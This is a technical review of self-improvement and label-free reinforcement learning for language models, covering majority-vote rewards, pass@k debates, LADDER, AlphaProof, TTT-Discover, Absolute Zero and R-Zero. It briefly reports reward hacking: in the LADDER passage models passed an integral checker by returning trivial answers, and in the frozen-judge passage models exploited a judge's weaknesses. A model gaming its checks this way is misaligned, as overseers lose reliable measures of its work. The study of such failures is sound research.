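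Training Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B on unlabelled questions raised their scores by up to 20.6 points on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by up to 20.3 on ResearchQA, a test of research questions. A separate grader, hidden from the training process, scored fresh responses to the training questions without using the criteria that the models wrote for themselves. The models therefore did not only learn to satisfy their own judge, but the hidden grader may share some of that judge's preferences, such as for longer and more thorough answers.

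Gains on other tests were smaller. The average over six benchmarks, including four the models had not trained on, rose by up to 8.1 points. If the largest gains all came from the same model, its scores on those four rose by only about two points on average.

*SERL* (2025) also applies self-improvement to open-ended tasks such as summarising and writing. A few dozen training steps raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 7.5%, after correcting for answer length.

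### Training the judge as well

Judging was easier than solving when the question contained everything needed to check an answer and the model could carry out the check. Countdown met both conditions. Only the largest models could carry out the check for Sudoku, and trivia questions did not contain the information needed to check an answer. But if the same model is both judging and being trained, its ability to judge changes too.

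Self-verification can improve at first. After one round of self-judged training on Knights and Knaves, Gemma 3 4B accepted 31 of 50 correct solutions and only 9 of 50 wrong ones. Its a/b ratio rose from 1.24 to 3.4, even though training rewarded it only for solving puzzles. That ratio would be enough to put the correct answer to problem B ahead if the model rejected the leading wrong answer as readily as other wrong answers.

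The improvement shrank with each self-judged round, from 9.7 points to 2.6 and then 0.8. Song and colleagues found the same pattern on GSM8K, where the gap for Qwen1.5 models fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. This happened about as quickly for models with 72 billion parameters as for those with 7 billion. Pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k, possibly because the models rejected correct answers that they rarely gave.

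We would expect this from a filter applied repeatedly. Training removes the mistakes that the judge can detect, so the remaining mistakes are increasingly ones it accepts. The ratio a/b on new attempts then approaches 1, and the judgements stop helping, even if the model judges the original attempts as well as before.

A frozen judge, as in SERPO, keeps the standard fixed, but the model being trained may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues saw this when they used a frozen copy of the base model to score responses by self-certainty. SERPO's changing criteria may make such exploitation harder. In a run of 45 passes through the questions, SERPO's HealthBench score continued to rise after the 30th pass.

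Other methods train the judging ability directly. *EvoLM* (2026) alternates between training a model to write criteria and training it to answer, and learns which criteria are useful by comparing responses from different stages of training. The criteria from its Qwen3-8B model did 25.7% better than GPT-4.1's on RewardBench 2, which tests how well a judge picks the better response. A model trained with these criteria averaged 69.3% on a set of benchmarks, 3.9% better than one trained with GPT-4.1's criteria. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model for all the roles and also has it check its own criteria.

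The *EvoLM* results show that a model can learn to judge better without labels, at least for a time. But comparing responses from different stages of training helps the judge only if the later responses are better. If they are worse, the comparison could teach the judge to prefer worse answers, and the scores inside the training loop would keep rising.

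## Whether training with true answers exceeds the base model

A majority vote gives a noisy copy of the rewards an answer key would give. If training on the correct rewards only sharpens a model, training on the noisy copy is unlikely to do more. The dispute over label-free training therefore depends partly on an older dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each attempt against the true answer or runs tests on it.

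### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the success rate on the training questions with one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell steadily.

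Training on true answers can make some correct solutions less likely because it reinforces only those it samples. If a correct answer has a probability of 0.01, eight attempts all miss it 92% of the time, and the question then gives GRPO no training signal. Updates from other questions still change the shared weights, which can lower that answer's probability further.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the base model and stay within its limits. On AIME 2024, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. On Minerva, training increased both the number of problems with accuracy near 100% and the number with zero accuracy.

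They also measured how predictable the trained model's responses were to the base model, using *perplexity*. For a response of T tokens, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ_t log p(token t | question, earlier tokens) )

A text has low perplexity when the base model assigns it a high probability. On two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had about the same perplexity as the base model's more typical responses.

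This evidence is weaker than the pass@k curves because it covers only two problems and because perplexity averages over tokens, which can hide a few decisive choices. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives ten of them a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.9. Perplexity rises by only 3%, but the whole response becomes more than a trillion times less likely.

The same tests did show an expansion in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from a stronger model's written solutions. It stayed well above its base model along the whole pass@k curve, so pass@k can detect new abilities when a model acquires them from a teacher.

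### Lucky guesses, finite samples and lost variety

One objection is that a base model given many attempts may reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading each model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved, where its accuracy was above zero but below 5%. On GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 such problems had at least one sound solution, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The programming benchmarks showed the same crossing curves, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing therefore probably explains little of the base models' lead.

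The choice of k is harder to defend, because pass@k cannot distinguish solutions a model never produces from those it produces rarely. Yue and colleagues reply that the base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a feasible number to run, so pass@k is still a reasonable measure of what a model can do in practice.

A third objection is that pass@k at large k measures variety as well as ability. Training makes a model's attempts more alike, so later attempts add less. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. The test does not fully answer the objection, because a higher temperature adds randomness at every token and cannot easily restore a method that training has made very unlikely.

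### New solutions hidden by larger losses

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. If an attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, a small increase in p raises the problem's pass@k at the rate

k · (1 − p)^(k − 1)

The rate at which pass@256 rises with p, the chance that a single attempt is correct, is 256 when p is zero and about 4 × 10^−13 when p is 1/8. Training usually samples eight attempts per problem, so one success suggests that p is about 1/8. Further updates on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256, and they continue to concentrate the model's outputs.

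The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs. Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They then tracked individual problems on those two tests and AIME 2025. The base model had failed all 256 attempts at 265 of the problems. After two passes, the trained model solved 70 of these at least once. By the end of training it solved 38 of them, but it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

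Many of the 70 gains could be sampling noise. A model with a small, unchanged chance of solving a problem can easily get no correct answers in one set of 256 attempts and one in the next. Only three of the 70 problems had at least five correct answers. If the success rate is unchanged and two sets of 256 attempts contain five correct answers in total, all five fall in the second set about 3% of the time, so this would happen by chance in about three of a hundred such problems.

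The tracking experiment is good evidence that training removes solutions, but weak evidence that it adds them. By the end of training, 32 problems had gone from at least five correct answers to zero, while three had gone from zero to at least five. If the model's ability to solve these problems had not changed, gains and losses of this size should have been about equally common.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues grouped problems by how many of eight attempts were correct and trained on one group at a time. Training only on problems where all eight attempts were wrong raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Groups with more correct attempts tended to produce larger declines.

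Under GRPO, a group of failures produces no update, but this training used a different algorithm. Each wrong attempt earned a reward of −1, and the researchers did not subtract the group's mean. Every update on the lowest bucket therefore made the sampled wrong attempts less likely, which left more probability for everything else. Suppose the common wrong answers to a question fall from 60% of the probability to 30%, and all the other answers grow in proportion. A correct answer's probability would rise from 0.001 to 0.00175, and its chance of appearing in 256 attempts would rise from 23% to 36%. This gain would come from more varied answers, without the model learning how to solve the problem.

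The lowest bucket also includes problems the model can solve. A problem with a 5% success rate lands there about 66% of the time, even though the model would almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts.

Chen and colleagues turned the result into a training method that gives most weight to problems with few or no successes and skips those with at least four out of eight. Pass@256, in percent, came out as follows:

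| Benchmark | Base model | Standard policy-gradient training | Training weighted towards unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The new method also raised pass@1 on every benchmark, by 2.5 to 12.7 points. Training on true answers therefore doesn't have to reduce the range of problems a model can solve. The only evidence of expansion comes from AIME 2025, where 10 points is three problems. Each method also had only one training run.

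### Longer training and a larger model

Other groups report clearer gains. Unlike Yue and colleagues, *ProRL* (May 2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, found improvements even on tasks where the base model failed at every k tested. The base model may still have been able to solve those tasks, but too rarely for a correct solution to appear in the samples.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a trillion-parameter base model directly by reinforcement learning, without human-written solutions. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 continued to climb. The researchers describe a phase of discovery followed by a longer phase of sharpening. If this pattern is general, comparing pass@1 over the later part of a run would show only sharpening, even if the model had gained solutions earlier.

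The early rise has another possible explanation. The reward also required a set format, and the researchers gradually raised the limit on response length from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Learning to finish long answers in that format could make some solutions count for the first time. Tang and colleagues themselves interpret the early phase as unlocking dormant abilities, and still call pre-training knowledge a rigid upper bound.

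Model size made a large difference to the scores reached after training. The trillion-parameter model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, compared with 71.7% for a 104-billion-parameter model after 5,200 steps. The larger model also started with more knowledge, so its higher score does not show that it went further beyond its own prior.

### A few worked solutions from a teacher

A teacher can provide the first success on a problem the model keeps failing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined a small amount of such help with ordinary GRPO. Each of their three rounds worked as follows:

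1. The model attempted every training problem up to 256 times, which showed how many attempts it needed for a first success.
2. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 to 43 problems that the model solved rarely or not at all, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them.
3. GRPO trained the model on a range of problems chosen to include both hard ones and enough solvable ones to learn from.

Training with a teacher raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, across five models and three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO, without the teacher, lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models had failed all 256 attempts on 538 test problems, and could solve 226 of these after training with the teacher.

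Better answer formatting probably accounts for a good deal of the gains. Qwen3-8B started at only 20.3% on MATH-500, although Zuo and colleagues measured 82.3% for the same model with its thinking mode off. The teacher had to put every final answer in a box, so a few dozen examples could have taught the models to present answers they could already find. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO without a teacher also raised pass@256 on all three benchmarks, and by more than the curriculum did on two of them. The paper also gives inconsistent pass@1 figures for some models, including 63.9% and 46.1% for one model on the same test.

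Even if all the gains were real, they would show only that a little outside help can make reinforcement learning useful on problems where it otherwise has nothing to reinforce. The teacher's solutions bring in outside information, so the gains would not show that a model can exceed its limits on its own.

### Counting the successes that training needs

These results conflict less if exceeding the base model depends on how often a new behaviour succeeds during training. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested this in a text game where they controlled everything a model had seen before.

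In the game, a player has two tools for getting past an obstacle such as a locked chest. The usual tool, a key, works 80% of the time. In a few games the lock has changed, and only the other tool works. One failure with the key may be bad luck, but after two failures switching tools is better. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million recorded games and varied how often those games showed the player making this switch. They then trained the models further with a simple form of GRPO that rewarded winning.

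When the recorded games contained the switch in one of every 23 decisions after two failures, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch. None of 90 runs learned to switch when it appeared in one of every 232 such decisions or less often. In those 90 runs, training kept rewarding the key, which reduced the base model's small probability of switching by a quarter to a half.

The models usually learned to switch for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none. Of 210 runs, they learned to switch for none in 138, for all nine in 53, and for only some in 19.

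A count made before training predicted which runs would succeed. Let q_i be the probability that one attempt by the base model at problem i switches at the right time and wins. If each problem appears r times, with N attempts each time, the expected number of groups with at least one such win is

D = Σ_i r · (1 − (1 − q_i)^N)

A run had about a 10% chance of learning the switch with 10 successful groups, a 50% chance with about 35, and about a 90% chance with 80.

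The count is of successful groups because a second success in the same group adds little. With q = 0.05, reaching 35 successful groups takes about 830 attempts in groups of eight, but about 2,330 in groups of 64. In the experiment, nine of ten runs learned the switch with groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten did with groups of 256, given the same total number of attempts.

Whether a run learned a rare switch therefore depended on how many attempts training included. The researchers took the switch that no run had learned and gave training four or eight times as many attempts. Fifteen of 20 runs then learned it, compared with the 15.1 predicted from the count.

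Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also varied the learning rate, algorithm and model size, and the count remained the best predictor in every setting. However, the threshold changed, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters, so the figure of 35 should not be assumed to apply to mathematics problems. The general finding that a behaviour has to succeed in enough groups before training can spread it is likely to hold more widely, because it follows from how GRPO works.

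It also helps to explain the results on larger models. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability 0.005. In a test with 256 attempts, there is a 28% chance that every attempt fails and the problem is counted as unsolved. Training with eight attempts per pass still has about a 55% chance of producing at least one success in 20 passes. Longer training allows more attempts, while a teacher or a stronger base model makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

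A curriculum can do the same without a teacher. *h1* (2025) joined GSM8K problems into chains and trained a model on longer and longer ones. Training on chains of one length made the model solve slightly longer chains often enough to learn from them, much as in the experiment on adding ever longer numbers.

A model can learn to use a behaviour on problems where that behaviour never succeeded during training. In one run of the text game, the model never tried the other tool on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned the general rule from the other obstacles. Reinforcement learning can solve a problem like C, which the base model never solves, in this way if the base model already shows the necessary skill, even rarely, and the skill succeeds often enough on other problems.

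### Where the trained model departs from the base model

If training only sharpens the base model's distribution, sampling the base model differently should reproduce the gains from training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO on true answers. On 120 AIME problems, Karan and Du's power sampling, which favours complete responses to which the base model assigns high probability, did not consistently beat greedy decoding. On MATH-500, it raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the trained model reached 84.4%.

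A different intervention recovered most of the gain. The researchers let the base model write the response but compared its most likely next token with the trained model's at every step. When the tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions, the researchers used the trained model's choice.

| Method on 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
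| The same, with the base model's top token where the models differ | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| Base model with the trained model's tokens where they differ | 18.4 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

The inserted tokens recovered about 90% of the gain in pass@1. The trained model's habitual opening word alone accounted for about a third of the gain. The rest came mostly from later choices, which simple rules did not reproduce. One such rule, forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of position, cut its accuracy to 4.5%, even though the trained model often uses the word.

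These results count against the view that training only raises the probability of whole responses that the base model already prefers. They do not show that the trained model found solutions that the base model could not find. A differing token is one the base model did not rank first, but it may have been a close second. The differing four per cent amounts to about 250 tokens in a typical response, and most of these are ordinary changes of wording.

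At 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so the trained model had lost its lead, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The base model with inserted tokens solved 67.5%, a statistically significant lead over the trained model but not over the base model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that inserting tokens keeps much of the useful change from training without the full loss of variety. Training can improve decisions without making any solution possible for the first time, and this distinction also applies to the 29 GSM8K problems that Du and colleagues examined.

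### What a majority vote does to a rare success

Training on true answers can enable a model to solve problems that the base model doesn't solve in a fixed number of attempts, but the training has to build on correct answers that the model samples. When a majority vote determines the reward, many of those correct answers go unrewarded.

Suppose a model attempts a question 64 times, giving the correct answer once and the leading wrong answer 22 times. If GRPO trains on all 64 attempts and rewards those that match the true answer, the one correct attempt gets an advantage of about +7.9 and each of the others about −0.13. If it rewards those that match the majority vote instead, the correct attempt gets −0.72 and the 22 attempts with the leading wrong answer get +1.38 each. The single correct attempt would have started learning under true labels, but training on the majority vote makes the correct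 answer less likely.

More training does not fix this. A correct answer with a probability of 1/64 appears in about 63% of groups of 64 attempts, so training with an answer key would reward it in most passes. It would almost never win a vote against an answer given in a third of the attempts. In the terms of the text game, extra passes with true labels add successful groups, while extra passes with voted labels add almost none and keep penalising the solution.

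Transfer from other questions is the more promising route. If a rare method reaches the majority answer on an easier question, it earns a reward, and the model may then apply it to a harder one. Label-free training can therefore spread a rare skill. However, the vote rewards common methods equally when they reach the same answer, and it penalises the rare method on hard questions where only that method works.

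Direct measurements of pass@k after label-free training mostly agree with this account, though k was smaller than in the studies with true answers. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, TTRL usually lowered pass@16, but their reward for varied reasoning raised it. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* reports gains on problems that the base model had repeatedly failed, but with too few samples to show whether training taught the model to solve them or only made it solve them more often.

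## Test-time training with a checker outside the model

A program that can check answers rewards a correct answer even if it appears only once in 64 attempts, whereas a majority vote would penalise it. The program doesn't need to be given the correct answer in advance, because it can test an integral numerically, verify a formal proof line by line, or run code. Under the data processing argument, the result of this check is a signal from outside the model, so the training loop is no longer closed.

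But a checker, like an answer key, cannot reward a correct answer that never appears, as happened on problem C. Two of the systems, LADDER and AlphaProof, get around this by training on related problems, some of which the model can already solve. A third, TTT-Discover, works on problems with a numerical score, so an attempt can improve on earlier ones without solving the problem completely. To judge whether training took any of these systems beyond the prior, we need to know what the model could find without that training in the same number of attempts.

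### Easier versions of an integral

Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, trained models to find indefinite integrals. An integral can be hard to find but is easy to check. If F is a correct solution for the function f, then over any short interval from a to b where f is well behaved,

F(b) − F(a) = the integral of f from a to b

The checking program picks five random points between −10 and 10 and compares the proposed solution with a numerical integral over an interval of length 0.1 around each. It accepts the solution if they differ by no more than 1%. Early in the project, models learned to pass by returning trivial answers, such as the integral sign itself, so the researchers added filters. Models can therefore exploit an outside checker too, but people can find and fix the flaw.

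The training problems come from the model:

1. The model lists ways to change an integral, such as lowering an exponent or simplifying a denominator.
2. The researchers pick three to five of these changes at random and ask the model for ten easier variants at a time.
3. The model then writes variants of the variants, up to three levels deep.
4. GRPO trains the model on all the variants, using the checker's verdict as the reward.

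The model often misjudges how hard a variant is. In one of the paper's examples, the original integrand, (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1), simplifies to 1/(x² + 1), whose integral is standard in calculus textbooks. The supposedly easier variant, x²/(x⁴ + 1), is much harder to integrate. Such mistakes waste computation but do little damage, because a variant that the model never solves earns no reward.

The first experiment used Llama 3.2 3B and 110 problems that GPT-4o could solve but the Llama model could not. The training set was about 5,000 generated variants of ten of these problems, and the test set was the other 100. The untrained model scored 1% with one attempt and 2% with ten. After training on the variants, it scored 82%. Training on the ten original problems alone never raised the score above 3%, and the score fell to zero within 30 steps. The variants probably helped by giving the model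 its first successes.

Ten attempts per problem are too few to be sure that the model acquired new mathematical ability, as Simonds and Yoshiyama conclude. The untrained model failed all ten attempts on each of 98 problems, which suggests that its average success rate on them was below about 0.3%. At exactly 0.3%, it would have a 54% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, so it might have solved many of these problems with more attempts. Some of its failures may also have been notation errors, because it had to write its answers in the syntax of SymPy, a Python algebra library. Even so, the model went from almost never solving these problems to solving most of them on the first attempt, without seeing their answers.

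The second experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1. Training on 9,000 variants of questions from past qualifying exams for the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, raised its score on the 20-question 2025 exam from 50% to 73%.

Simonds and Yoshiyama then added a last stage that they called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a month before Zuo and colleagues used the name for a different method. For each question the model still fails, Simonds and Yoshiyama generate about 800 variants, train on those for 100 steps with the numerical checker, and restore the original weights before the next question. Zuo and colleagues instead train on a whole set of test questions and reward agreement with the majority.

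This stage raised the score from 73% to 90%, a gain of three to four questions. A question counted as solved if the model answered it correctly at any point during training, so the result is closer to pass@k than to pass@1. The researchers therefore compared it with 100 attempts per question by the same model without the last stage, and test-time training still did better. This is the right kind of comparison, but it rests on very few questions.

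The original model solved none of these extra questions when it went through the last stage without the earlier LADDER training. It seems to have needed that broader training first, which fits the finding that reinforcement learning can strengthen only skills that already succeed often enough.

### Hundreds of thousands of variants of one theorem

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. A network with three billion parameters suggests the next steps of a proof and estimates how many remain, and a search program explores the most promising paths.

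AlphaProof relied on a lot of human mathematics before test time. The network first learned from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. It then practised on about 80 million Lean problems, learning only from proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. A version of Google's Gemini had translated these problems from roughly a million in ordinary language. A mistranslated problem could still be useful because AlphaProof might prove or disprove the statement as written, whereas a majority vote gives even an ill-posed question a label.

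This main training gives some evidence of progress beyond what search could reach. By the end, the network solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with only 300 search simulations per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

For a theorem that still resists proof, AlphaProof goes through a further stage at test time:

1. Gemini writes variants of the theorem in Lean, including special cases, generalisations, possible intermediate results and analogous statements. A program adds more by changing individual assumptions or goals.
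2. The most promising variants become starting points for new ones, for up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of distinct variants.
3. A copy of the network trains on the theorem and its variants together, using every proof or disproof that Lean accepts, until it proves the theorem or the computing budget runs out.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The budgets are averages per problem, measured in the running time of one of Google's TPU chips.

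| Method | Computing budget | IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search only | 12 hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Test-time training | 50 days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Test-time training | 500 days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The IMO set contains 258 past problems, excluding geometry, and the Putnam set contains 189 from an American undergraduate competition. Test-time training added about 15 points on the IMO set and 17 on the Putnam set, but it used 1,000 times as much computation as the longest search. Increasing the search from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, had already added 10.5 and 11.5 points. If search kept improving at the same rate for each tenfold increase, running it for 500 days would add about another 12 and 13.5 points. Training would then be ahead by only two or three points, or about six problems on each set.

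This extrapolation is rough, and the gains from search may well shrink as the easier problems run out. Hubert and colleagues argue that training often finds proofs that more search would not, but the table does not settle this because it has no search result at the same budget.

AlphaProof also attempted the 2024 IMO after the researchers had stopped its main training and fixed its settings, so it could not have memorised the solutions. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean. AlphaProof proved three of them after two to three days of test-time training on each. One of the three was the hardest problem of the competition, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems.

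Some of these problems require an answer as well as a proof, and the checker's ability to reject the model's answers was especially useful for them. Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers to each one. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest. It could disprove a wrong answer no matter how often Gemini had proposed it.

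### One open problem with a numerical score

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a single unsolved problem to find one solution better than any known before. Their method, TTT-Discover, can succeed even if most attempts in a run fail, as long as one beats the best known solution.

The model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, writes a program at each attempt. For a mathematics problem, the program spends up to ten minutes searching for a numerical construction, and a separate program checks and scores the result. Training lasts 50 steps of 512 attempts each, or 25,600 in total, and costs about $500 per problem.

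TTT-Discover differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in two ways. The first is its objective, which favours the best attempts over a good average:

log of the average of e^(βR) over the attempts

Here R is an attempt's score, and a larger β puts more weight on the top scores. Leaving out the KL term, an attempt's advantage is

e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR)) − 1

Suppose three attempts score 0, 2 and 3. Subtracting the mean, as GRPO does, gives advantages of −1.67, +0.33 and +1.33. With β = 2, the new objective gives −0.99, −0.64 and +1.64. The middle attempt scores above average, but the new objective makes it less likely because another attempt scored higher. The method adjusts β during training because a fixed value can make early training unstable or later improvements too small to matter.

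The method also lets attempts build on earlier solutions. It chooses a starting solution s by the highest value of

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

where Q is the best score reached from s so far, P depends on the rank of s among the stored solutions, n counts how often the search has built on s or its descendants, T is the total number of expansions, and c controls exploration. The second term gives neglected solutions another chance.

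For each main problem, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also took the best of 25,600 attempts by the untrained model. The arrows show whether a lower or higher score is better.

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Untrained, best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap ↓ | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality ↓ | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
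| Second autocorrelation inequality ↑ | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| GPU program on an H100, microseconds ↓ | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Scheduling contest, millions of points ↑ | 847.67 | 848.37 | 772.43 | 848.41 |

The Erdős problem, from 1955, involves splitting the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size and counting the pairs, one number from each set, that differ by a given amount. The goal is to find how small the largest of these counts can be as a fraction of n. TTT-Discover improved the upper bound with a construction that anyone can check by calculation. The untrained model also beat the previous record, so a new record alone does not show that training was necessary.

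Training did better than the same number of independent attempts without training on every problem in the table, by a wide margin on the GPU program. But that baseline is weak, because the trained model could also build on earlier solutions. The researchers therefore tested training and the reuse of earlier solutions separately on the GPU program. The table for this test gives the running time of the best program in microseconds; the fastest human entry took 1,371.

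| Model | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Trained for a good average | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Trained for the best result | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning from scratch barely improved on sampling. Building on earlier solutions cut the time by more than 60% without any training, and training for the best result cut it by another 42%. The untrained model's programs stopped getting faster at about 2,000 microseconds, while the trained model kept finding faster ones with the same number of attempts. Of the three systems, this one gives the clearest evidence that updating the weights found solutions that sampling and search did not, though the evidence comes from one problem and apparently one run per setting.

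The benefit was smaller elsewhere. On a test of removing noise from cell data, TTT-Discover scored 0.71 and an evolutionary search with the untrained model scored 0.70. TTT-Discover did not significantly beat the best human entry on a second GPU task, and it missed the record on the second autocorrelation inequality. It also needs a score that rises gradually as solutions improve, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave problems with only right or wrong answers to future work.

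*CURIO* (2026) applies test-time learning to seven similar problems, including the Erdős problem and packing 26 circles into a square. Each problem has a program that scores candidates and gives zero reward to any that break the rules.

### Self-play with a code interpreter

In these systems, people chose the target problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had the model set its own tasks as well, starting from a single program that returns its input unchanged.

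Each task involves a Python program, an input and an output. The model has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Python runs the proposed program to confirm that it works and gives the same result twice. Python then checks the model's answers, so a wrong answer doesn't count as right however often the model gives it.

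The same model proposes and solves the tasks. If a share s of its attempts at a task succeed, the reward for proposing that task is 1 − s, or zero if every attempt fails. A task that the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one that it solves seven times earns 0.125. This favours tasks that the model solves only occasionally, where a majority vote is most likely to be wrong.

With greedy decoding, training on these tasks raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's mathematics average from 23.9% to 39.1% and its programming average from 56.6% to 61.6%. The mathematics gain is striking because the model trained only on code. But the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B gained 10.9 points in mathematics and finished at about 38%, close to the 37.0% of the official instruction-tuned version. Some of the improvement may therefore be what any post-training gives a base model. Greedy scores also cannot show whether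 the trained model solves problems that it could not solve before, even with many attempts.

The gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points overall for a 3-billion-parameter model to 13.2 for one with 14 billion. On tasks like those used in training, the smallest model levelled off, while the larger ones kept improving after 200 steps. Even if a perfect checker makes every reward correct, the model may stop inventing tasks it can learn from.

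### Self-play with majority votes

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used two copies of a model and no outside checker. One, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, answers each of them ten times. If a share p of the answers agree with the majority, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2 · |p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for repeating similar questions. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The Solver then trains on questions where three to seven answers out of ten agree, with the majority answer as the label.

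In the short run, R-Zero scored higher than Absolute Zero. The table gives averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 46.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 52.7 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 36.6 | 38.5 |

The comparison favours R-Zero because it trained on mathematics and Absolute Zero trained on code, but it still shows that an outside checker does not guarantee higher scores, especially when the tasks it can check differ from the ones that matter.

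VentureBeat reported that the accuracy of R-Zero's labels, as judged by a stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third. As the Challenger wrote harder questions, the Solver's majority answer was more often wrong, and nothing in the loop could detect the errors. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score rose from 42.6% to 49.1% over three rounds, then fell to 46.5% in the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round. Huang and colleagues conclude that a larger model delays the decline but does not prevent it.

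### Why self-play stalls

Invalid questions were also a cause, along with wrong labels. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, used a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to examine R-Zero's questions. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The invalid ones lacked information, contradicted themselves or were ambiguous.

R-Zero's filter made this worse. It was expected to remove ill-posed questions, but only 27.6% of the questions that passed it in the fifth round were valid. A defective question can easily split the Solver's answers, so it looks like a question of suitable difficulty. A defective program run in an interpreter would normally have crashed or given inconsistent results.

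To measure the harm from invalid questions, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and then separately on the same set with those 507 repaired. The final average was 46.5% with the original set and 49.9% with the repaired one. They also found that just three types of question made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero's repetition penalty missed much of this because it compared wording, and so it treated questions of the most common type as 22 different groups.

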